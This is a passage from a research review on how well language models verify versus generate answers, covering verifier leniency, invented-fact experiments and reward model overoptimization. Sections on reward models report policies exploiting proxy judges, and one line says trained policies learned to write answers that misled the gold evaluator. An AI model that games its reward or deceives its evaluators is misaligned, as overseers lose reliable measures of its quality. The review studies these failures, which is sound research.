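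The table is also hard to interpret because it reports plain accuracy. If more than 69.5% of the solutions were correct, a verifier that accepted everything would score higher than every model in the table. Some of the changes may therefore come from models accepting more or fewer solutions, rather than judging them better.

Answer training may also have been too weak for a fair test at 1.5 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 answers, accuracy rose after training from 52.2% to 54.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 22.4% to 23.4% on OlympiadBench. Voting can hide improvements in individual answers, but these figures don't show whether verification would have improved if generation had improved more.

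### When learning to judge improves answers

The copies trained only on judgements also became good generators. Across six mathematics benchmarks, they averaged 21.7% at 1.5 billion parameters, 29.5% at 3 billion and 38.4% at 7 billion. The copies trained on answers averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. At 7 billion parameters, the judgement-trained copy used about a quarter as many tokens as the answer-trained one, but it scored much lower on the 2025 AIME problems (11.7% against 18.1%).

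Judgement training may help because the model learns to notice mistakes while it is reasoning. To test this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue them. The judgement-trained model recovered significantly more often than the original model, and the answer-trained model did only slightly better than the original. This supports the idea that judging ability can carry over into generation, as Lu and colleagues' explanation requires. It also suggests that reinforcement learning on answers doesn't always teach effective self-checking.

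Judgement training also made the smallest model's self-checks more useful. When Chen and colleagues combined the model's verdicts with majority voting, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. The same procedure lowered the answer-trained model's accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and raised it by only 0.2 on OlympiadBench. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best overall, with average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes.

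### How rewards for answers can make a verifier lenient

Reinforcement learning can also change how strict a verifier is without making it better at telling right from wrong. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this in tiny models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku so they could check every step automatically.

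The models proposed one step at a time, labelled it correct or incorrect, and tried again if they had labelled it incorrect. In one version the model labelled the step as a whole, and in the other it checked each part separately. Yu and colleagues first trained the models on examples with correct labels, then used GRPO to reward correct final answers, with no direct reward for accurate labels.

The table shows the effect of GRPO on multiplication problems whose larger number had six to eight digits. Error rates are in per cent. The last column gives the benefit of the model's own checks in percentage points, calculated from the paper's figures as final accuracy with the checks minus final accuracy without them.

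| Model and type of check | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Benefit of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M, whole step | 2.4 → 55.5 | 23.6 → 1.8 | 5.3 → 3.4 |
| 16M, whole step | 1.4 → 9.3 | 13.9 → 1.1 | 11.5 → 5.9 |
| 4M, each part | 3.3 → 24.2 | 25.1 → 5.0 | 4.2 → 1.3 |
| 16M, each part | 2.5 → 25.2 | 7.0 → 3.1 | 10.5 → 1.5 |

In every row, the model became more lenient and its checks became less useful. Final accuracy still rose because the models proposed better steps, so final accuracy alone would not show the change in the verifier. For the 4-million-parameter model with whole-step checks, the share of correct steps rose from 77.6% to 89.9%, and final accuracy with checking rose from 62.2% to 77.0%.

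Yu and colleagues explain the leniency by the cost of retries. If a share μ of proposed steps is correct, a solution with *n* accepted steps takes an average of

*n* ÷ [μ·TPR + (1 − μ)·*F*]

proposals. Take a ten-step problem with μ = 0.8. A strict verifier with a TPR of 0.76 and *F* at 0.02 needs about 16 proposals, while a lenient one with a TPR of 0.98 and *F* at 0.55 needs about 11.

With unlimited retries, the strict verifier would still be much better. Its accepted steps would be correct 99.3% of the time, giving a 94% chance of getting all ten right, compared with 27% for the lenient verifier. Leniency helps during training because the number of steps is limited and a model may repeat the same mistake when it retries.

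In another experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the 4-million-parameter model's verdicts with ones that had fixed error rates, and let the model choose when to check. The verifier accepted 10% of wrong steps throughout. When it also rejected 10% of correct steps, the model learned to check about 60% of its steps. When it rejected 40%, the model stopped checking. How often a model checks its work therefore depends partly on how often the verifier rejects correct steps.

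Models that gave one verdict on a whole Sudoku step became more lenient. But on puzzles with 36 to 53 blanks, the false-accept rate of the 16-million-parameter model that checked each part barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.9%. This model rarely rejected correct entries to begin with, and its benefit from checking rose from 11.0 to 13.7 points.

The multiplication results resemble what Lu and colleagues found in Qwen, where post-training also led models to accept more of their own wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones. But a general rise in leniency would make models worse at judging answers from other model families, and the Qwen models got better at this. Tiny models trained on one task may also have simpler ways to earn rewards than large language models. Yu and colleagues' results show that rewarding answers can make a verifier more lenient, but they don't measure how much this contributes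 to the trend in large models.

### Keeping the verifier in step

If training the generator closes the gap, developers can also train the verifier. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes this approach in a 560-billion-parameter model that uses about 27 billion parameters per token. When the generator stops improving during reinforcement learning, training switches to a phase where the model judges its own attempts, with an emphasis on hard cases. The team makes the effect of this training depend on the quality of the attempts, so the model can't benefit from writing poor answers that are easy to judge.

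The team reports that this made training faster and improved the model's answers, but gives no figures in its description of the method. Its account adds little independent support for Chen and colleagues' findings, since several of those researchers also worked at Meituan. But the team also observed that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own attempts, which suggests that the difficulty extends well beyond small models.

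Poor judgement can also limit what a model learns from its own labels. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tests this with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma-3-4B judged each of its answers several times, and the researchers kept only the answers with a clear majority verdict. They then trained the model to prefer answers it had judged correct over those it had judged wrong.

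One round of training raised accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%, and the model also became better at verification, unlike the smallest model in Chen and colleagues' study. A second round raised accuracy to 43.3% at best with the model's own labels, but to 53.2% with correct labels. More training of this kind could therefore still improve the model a lot, but its own labels were too inaccurate to produce most of that gain.

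This limit depended on model size and on how the model used its judgements. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% after one round. A 12-billion-parameter model that revised its answers using its own feedback reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct labels. Larger models may therefore gain more from their own judgements, at least on puzzles like these.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a more elaborate attempt to keep verification ahead of generation in mathematical proofs. A proof can reach the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, so comparing final answers isn't enough. DeepSeek first trained a language model to find flaws in proofs, then used that model to train the generator. DeepSeek also trained the generator to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

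As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to judge. DeepSeek used more computation to check and automatically label the difficult proofs, and trained a better verifier on those labels. It could then use this verifier to train a stronger generator, and the cycle continued. A similar problem arises when a generator improves during training but its reward model does not.

Repeated checking can find flaws that a single check would miss, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose each check has an independent 30% chance of finding a real flaw in a flawed proof and a 10% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound one. Ten checks would find a real flaw in 97% of flawed proofs but also report a flaw in 65% of sound proofs. DeepSeek therefore added "meta-verification", which checks whether the reported flaws are real. If this removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and kept every real flaw,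 about 10% of sound proofs would be flagged.

The 97% figure depends on the checks being independent. If they miss the same flaws, the next verifier will learn from the automatic labels to accept those flaws. Training the verifier and generator together could then make this problem harder to fix.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* used extra computation at test time to reach gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results show that the generator and verifier work well together, but not whether the gap between them persisted. Determining that would require testing each version of the verifier on proofs from each version of the generator, with experts deciding which proofs are correct.

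## Controlled training on invented facts

Experimenters can use invented facts to measure how each extra exposure affects generation and verification. A model can't have seen these facts before, so the experimenters decide how often it sees each one and in what wording. A model's skill at mathematics, by contrast, comes from a huge number of scattered training examples, so researchers can't trace a change in the gap to particular ones. Individual real facts are easier to trace, but nobody can count how often a model has read that Paris is the capital of France.

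Davidson and colleagues used language models to invent 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One fact was that a remedy called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each of the 150 facts appeared in ten differently worded training sentences, so a model saw it ten times in each pass through the data. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 and 11), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14) and Qwen 3 (4 and 14).

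After every pass, the models had to produce the right answer, accept it when the question proposed it, and reject a wrong pairing. The training data contained only statements, not these questions. Each verification question was asked both as whether the answer was correct and as whether it was incorrect, so a model gained nothing by always agreeing. The verification scores are balanced accuracies.

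### Learning a fact

In every model, verification improved before generation. For a time, a model could verify facts well above chance while producing almost none of them. With more training, generation usually caught up. Larger models closed the gap in fewer passes, while the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended. Training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so developers who watch only the loss would miss both changes.

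Verification may lead partly because its test is easy. For these facts, Davidson and colleagues describe rejection questions that pair an invented name with a real one, for example by proposing Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. They chose real diseases because the training data doesn't establish whether an invented drug also cures another invented disease. But a model could get a perfect score by accepting any two invented names and rejecting any invented name paired with a real one, without learning which invented names belong together. A harder test would swap the answers of two invented facts, using relations that allow only one answer.

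### Forgetting it

To test how well the models retained the invented facts, the researchers then trained them on about 1,000 unrelated sentences about real facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off well above it, so the gap reopened. Verification levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts.

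Learning rate may explain part of the apparent effect of size, because the larger Llama and Gemma models continued training at lower learning rates than the smaller ones, and smaller updates would probably erase less. The Qwen models give the fairest comparison, since both sizes used the same learning rate and batch size in every phase and were pretrained on the same amount of text.

A drop in generation accuracy also doesn't always mean that a model has lost the facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions and found that its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. They examined 300 trivia questions that only the original model had answered correctly. On 77% of them, the fine-tuned model's answer was in the wrong format or too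 wordy. With four worked examples in the prompt, it answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

Format probably explains less of the collapse on invented facts. Davidson and colleagues' grading program accepted any answer that contained the right name. The model's loss on the original training sentences also rose as generation accuracy fell, which suggests that the association itself had weakened. But Davidson and colleagues don't report whether worked examples would have restored the answers, so some of the lost facts may still have been recoverable.

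### Replacing it

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence for a fact with a new answer. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the training data, which included no statement that the old answer was wrong. They report no clear effect of model size in this phase.

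Accepting both answers can be correct, since a disease can have two cures. It is a contradiction only for relations that allow a single answer, such as the current holder of an office.

Richer training data may also replace old answers more thoroughly. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 varied documents written as if a false claim were true. The model often used the false claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. But the tests scored which version an answer favoured and dropped ambiguous answers, so they could have missed a model that would accept both versions.

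Davidson and colleagues looked for a similar effect in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart. They asked the models whether a song held a given rank in a given week. The odds that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rejected a wrong song were about 40% lower if it had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random top-10 song. This is weaker evidence that outdated facts persist, because a song's rank in one week remains true after the chart changes. Gemini also confused later weeks about as often as earlier ones, which looks more like mixing up similar dates.

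### Frontier models and well-covered facts

Outside researchers can't control what Google's and OpenAI's models see in pretraining, so Davidson and colleagues used topics with different amounts of public coverage. They asked about S&P 500 index closing values, NBA game scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. For the rejection questions, they changed the index value by up to 2%, the scores by up to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers.

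The results resembled the learning phase. On the least-covered facts, models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage, they became better at verifying answers than producing them, and on the best-covered facts generation caught up. Models reached this last stage at earlier dates for the share index than for basketball, and never fully reached it for the lottery. The researchers had to assume how well each fact was covered, since they could not count how often it appeared in training.

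The averages are less clear evidence of a gap because guessing can raise verification accuracy above generation accuracy. Suppose a model either knows a fact and can both produce and verify it, or doesn't know it and guesses when asked to verify it, with a 50% chance of being right. If its generation accuracy is *a*, its verification accuracy will be *a* + (1 − *a*) ÷ 2. The last column applies this formula to the paper's averages across the three topics.

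| Model | Generation | Verification | Predicted verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

For every model except Nano, assuming that the model either knows a fact or guesses predicts its verification accuracy to within about 0.02. The averages therefore don't show that models recognise facts they can't produce, though they may hide such recognition for particular topics and years. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 had a generation accuracy of 0.50, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, giving a verification accuracy of 0.84 rather than the predicted 0.75. Its verdicts on some other facts must have been worse than guessing to offset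 such gains in the average.

Davidson and colleagues also report that the gap widens in smaller, distilled models, which are trained partly on a larger model's outputs. The plain difference between verification and generation accuracy does widen, but both accuracies fall, and generation falls further. Nano has the largest difference, 0.39, even though it verifies answers less accurately than guessing would. It also refused many generation questions but no verification questions, so its developer's choices about refusals may have widened the measured gap.

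### More reasoning effort

Raising the reasoning setting from low to medium had almost no effect on generation. GPT 5.4's generation score stayed at 0.45, while its verification accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.75. It correctly accepted more answers but correctly rejected fewer. The table gives both rates for all six models, with the ratio TPR ÷ *F* calculated from the paper's averages.

| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | TPR ÷ *F* |
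|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.54 → 0.43 | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 4.8 → 5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

The GPT models mostly became more lenient. Mini's verification accuracy rose by four points, but it also accepted 57% of wrong answers, up from 46%. The two larger Gemini models improved slightly on both rates, and the smallest became stricter.

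These results cover only a step from low to medium effort, and other studies have found that turning reasoning on helps recall considerably. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 short factual questions. It got 20.6% right without reasoning and 26.2% with the words "Let me think" repeated many times in place of reasoning, though the benefit shrank when the filler ran past about 2,000 tokens. Real reasoning helped more, partly because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer.

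The low setting may therefore provide most of the benefit. Lottery numbers also have few related facts that could prompt the right answer. The GPT and Gemini models also may not have learned to reason in ways that help recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to do this better. Davidson and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of trained models, so their results can't show how reasoning training changes the factual gap.

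### Where a fact lies on the exposure curve

If models need more exposures to produce a fact than to recognise it, a model learning the fact goes through a stage where it can recognise it but not yet produce it. This gap can be wider or narrower in larger models, depending on how often the fact appears in the training data. In a made-up example, a small model needs 10 exposures to recognise a fact and 40 to produce it, while a large one needs 5 and 20. If the fact appears 7 times, the large model can only recognise it and the small model can do neither, so only the large model has a gap. If the fact appears 30 times, the large model can do both but the small model can still only recognise it, so only the small model has a gap.

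Independent evidence supports the generation half of this account. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against a combination of model size and how often the topic appeared in training data. Larger models mainly extended recall to rarer topics.

But more exposure doesn't close every gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. As Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they failed to store fell from 85% to 23%, but a growing share of their errors involved facts they had stored but couldn't recall. Even the strongest models stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter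 to a third of them without reasoning.

Some of these failures occurred when a question reversed the order in the original text. Models often struggled to produce the answer to such a question, but they recognised it among multiple-choice options about as easily as for questions that kept the order, or more easily. A model can store a fact and still be better at recognising it than producing it.

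Song and colleagues found almost no benefit from filtering answers to Natural Questions. Based on the exposure curve, Davidson and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had seen these facts often enough for generation to catch up with verification. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because even the best Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong.

A difference in the tests explains the result better. Davidson and colleagues give the verifier the correct answer, but filtering can only select from answers the model has produced. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes facts that a model knows perfectly by internal measures but almost never generates. If the correct answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, 100 samples will include it only about 1% of the time, so even a perfect verifier would rarely find it. A model can recognise many facts it can't produce and still gain almost nothing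 from checking its own answers.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning on 150 facts differs from pretraining in ways that could change the size and duration of the gap. The models could already answer and judge questions, and each fact appeared in short, explicit sentences with little other material between repetitions. Davidson and colleagues conjecture that these clean sentences make their results a lower bound on the dynamics they observed.

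Evidence about how models learn facts makes that doubtful. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that training on bare lists of invented facts improved question answering less than training on more varied documents. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that varied restatements, questions and implications taught models to use a fact more flexibly than repeated statements did. Ordinary text could therefore teach generation with fewer exposures than these short sentences, so the number of exposures alone may not determine when the gap closes.

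Testing this would require controlling or counting how often a model sees each fact during pretraining. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted passages about fictional entities into pretraining data and tracked how the probabilities the model assigned to the facts rose and then fell. *LMEnt* (2025) counts how often the subject and answer of a real fact appear together in the training text, and records whether a model learns or forgets the fact between checkpoints. Researchers could add acceptance and rejection questions at each checkpoint, then repeat the test with models of several sizes trained on the same text in the same order.

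## Reward models and stronger policies

A reward model is a learned verifier that developers use to train a generator, or policy. The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so training may push the policy towards answers that score well without being good. The gap then lasts only as long as the reward model can still judge answers from a larger or longer-trained policy.

### The gold-evaluator design

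Tracking true quality throughout training takes a huge number of ratings, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then trained policies on a proxy's scores and scored the results with the gold model. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy's mistakes, which they call overoptimization.

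This design measures how well a proxy stands in for the gold evaluator. It can't detect mistakes that both make, or show whether people would agree with the gold evaluator's scores.

The gold evaluator had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policies were GPT-3 models that followed general instructions, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, *K*, to measure how far each policy had moved from its starting point. *K* is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's probability of writing a response to the starting policy's, averaged over the trained policy's responses. Picking the best of *n* samples gives a *K* of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000.

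Writing *d* for the square root of *K*, they fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the initial rise and β sets how soon the proxy's mistakes outweigh that rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

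Larger proxies delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as proxies grew. The formula puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). In a made-up example with α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from *K* = 7.4 to *K* = 20.1 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. A better reward model therefore lets the policy train longer and improve more.

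More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not.

### Larger reward models

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, looked for scaling laws in reward model training. Their method, POLAR, first trains the model without human labels. The model is given a reference response and two candidates, and learns to give a higher score to the candidate from the same policy as the reference. The method then fine-tunes the model on human rankings.

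In five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on held-out data followed power laws in parameter count *N* and training compute *C*:

*L* = 0.9 · *N*^(−0.0425)  and  *L* = 2.4 · *C*^(−0.0342)

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 3%, and increasing compute tenfold lowers it by about 8%. The fits are close (R² of about 0.99), but they describe how well a model can tell whether two responses share a source, not how much a policy will gain from training on that model's scores.

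That gain could differ even between reward models that predicted human preferences similarly well, such as the POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the smaller model raised the policy's average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 52.7%, while training with the larger one raised it to 56.3%. Leaving out the first stage of POLAR training also had little effect on preference tests, but it lowered the average score of a trained InternLM3-8B policy by 2.4 to 3.2 points. POLAR models are given a reference response with each answer they score, which makes their task easier than that of most verifiers in a generator–verifier comparison.

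*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that larger reward models help. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy separately with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Training with the largest produced the best scores on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, when scores were corrected for style. With the smallest, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

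### Judges that reason and judges that answer directly

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of both the judge and the policy in creative writing. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story with more votes in each pair. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

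Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from a gold evaluator's verdicts on human-written stories. At each size, one judge answered directly and learned by supervised fine-tuning, while another reasoned before answering and learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often on held-out pairs.

The researchers then used the judges to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online direct preference optimization (online DPO). At each step, a policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and training made that story more likely relative to the other. Every ten steps, the researchers collected new stories and calculated Elo ratings from the gold evaluator's comparisons. A 400-point lead in these ratings means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

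In seven of eight matched settings, the judge that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak rating, even though it was less accurate on the fixed pairs. Positive numbers in the table mean that direct answers did better.

| Policy | Judge | Difference in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
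| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |

The average difference of 126 points means the gold evaluator would prefer the direct judge's policy about 67% of the time. In the first four rows, where the judge size is fixed, the reasoning judge falls further behind as the policy grows. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they cover only variation in the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run per type of judge, so some differences could be due to chance.

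Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make it less useful for training a policy, even as its accuracy improved. A 4-billion-parameter judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 GRPO steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

Increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy with direct judges, the average of its five best ratings rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. With reasoning judges, however, the average fell from 1488 at 8 billion to 1437 at 14 billion. Raychev and colleagues caution that these results don't show that judging is harder than generating.

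They also caution against blaming reasoning for the reversal, because the two types of judge differed in training method as well as format. The gold evaluator may also have contributed, since it answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it and the direct judges may share preferences that have little to do with good writing. When a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, the direct judge's best policy began 94% of its stories with the same line, so a high rating didn't mean the stories were varied.

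### A study with the opposite result

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning judges trained better policies than direct judges did. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and their judges were Qwen3 models that mostly scored single answers from 0 to 9. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained Llama-3.1-8B to a much higher gold score than a 14-billion-parameter direct judge did. With direct judges, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward eventually fell.

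In both studies, the gold evaluator rated policies higher when they were trained with judges that worked the way it did, which meant answering directly in Raychev and colleagues' study and reasoning in Liu and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges on the gold evaluator's reasoning and found this essential. Raychev and colleagues couldn't do the same because their gold evaluator wrote no reasoning. The conflict between the studies may therefore have more to do with how closely a judge imitates the gold evaluator than with whether it reasons.

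Liu and colleagues also found that their most successful policies had learned to write answers that misled the gold evaluator. This makes gold scores least trustworthy after heavy training, when researchers most need them.

In both studies, however, accuracy on fixed examples was a poor predictor of training results. After fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges and direct judges differed much less in their agreement with the gold evaluator than in the policies they produced.

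### Do larger policies outrun their judges?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a reward model sooner than a smaller one, although they had expected it to. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimizing each against reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the gold scores peaked when the two policies had moved almost the same distance from their starting points. The difference between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both policies.

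*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) likewise found smaller gains for larger policies. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as policies grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Even an equally accurate reward model would add less to a policy that starts out better, so the smaller gains don't show that the reward model scored the larger policies' outputs less accurately.

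Dou and colleagues' results suggest that a larger reward model can keep gains from shrinking as the policy grows. With their 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.4 points and Qwen2.5-32B gained 4.1. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, both gained about 6.0, though two policies are too few to establish a rule.

Raychev and colleagues' results with reasoning judges look more worrying. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, but the 4-billion policy peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion policy near step 130. The 8-billion policy still had the highest peak of the four.

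This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured distance from the starting policy rather than training steps. But the different units alone cannot explain the difference in results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy moved a shorter distance in the same number of steps, so if both policies peaked at the same distance, the larger one would peak later in training. For both findings to hold in both studies, the larger Qwen3 policies must have moved from their starting points much faster than the smaller ones. Raychev and colleagues can't confirm this, because their surviving distance records include smoothed values and the processing isn't fully documented.

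The type of judge seems to matter more than policy size. With a direct judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450. The early decline may therefore come from weaknesses in the reasoning judge that the larger policy found sooner. Raychev and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. The studies also used different training algorithms, and Gao and colleagues' reward models output a single score rather than a written verdict. A fair test would train several policy sizes with both types of judge and record the distance at every checkpoint.

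### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. The gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset contains *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, and any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability *p*. A policy that moves no further than *K* from its start can then gain at most

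σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first limit, *K*, applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't strongly favour the best responses. The second comes from the data, since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The dataset contains no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*. The expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log *n*) above the mean, which grows very slowly with *n*.

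For example, if *p* is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, however far the policy moves. A million comparisons raise this limit only to 4.5σ. By the same formula, larger policies might gain less if their responses are more consistent in quality, because σ is then smaller and any reward model has less variation to select from.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to test the predicted effect of data. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy, the best gold reward followed the square root of log *M* closely (R² = 0.992), but log *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). The evidence for the square root was stronger with the larger proxies.

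These tests only selected or reweighted responses that the starting policy had already written. They show how much a proxy can gain from a fixed pool, but not what happens when training leads a policy to write new kinds of responses. The theory also assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise to other responses. It further assumes that researchers choose the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover developers who collect new labels as the policy changes.

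### A fixed judge and a moving policy

Raychev and colleagues' data show what can happen when a judge stays fixed for too long. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size rose from 1808 to 1972 in that judge's ratings. Its gold rating meanwhile fell from 803 to 501, so the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. By step 460, a policy trained with an ordinary Qwen3-4B judge, which had not been trained on gold verdicts, had a slightly higher gold rating of 542.

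This divergence is strong evidence of overoptimization against that judge, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy at each step. Measuring accuracy requires verdicts from both the proxy and the gold evaluator on the same pairs of new responses, and Raychev and colleagues couldn't reliably match the two sets of verdicts in their records.

A process reward model scores individual reasoning steps. In work on a method called PRIME, one such model lost accuracy during reinforcement learning when it was not updated. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, training on a process reward model's scores cut accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, describes both results. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often policies find exploitable errors, but they know of no study that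 has measured the rate directly during training.

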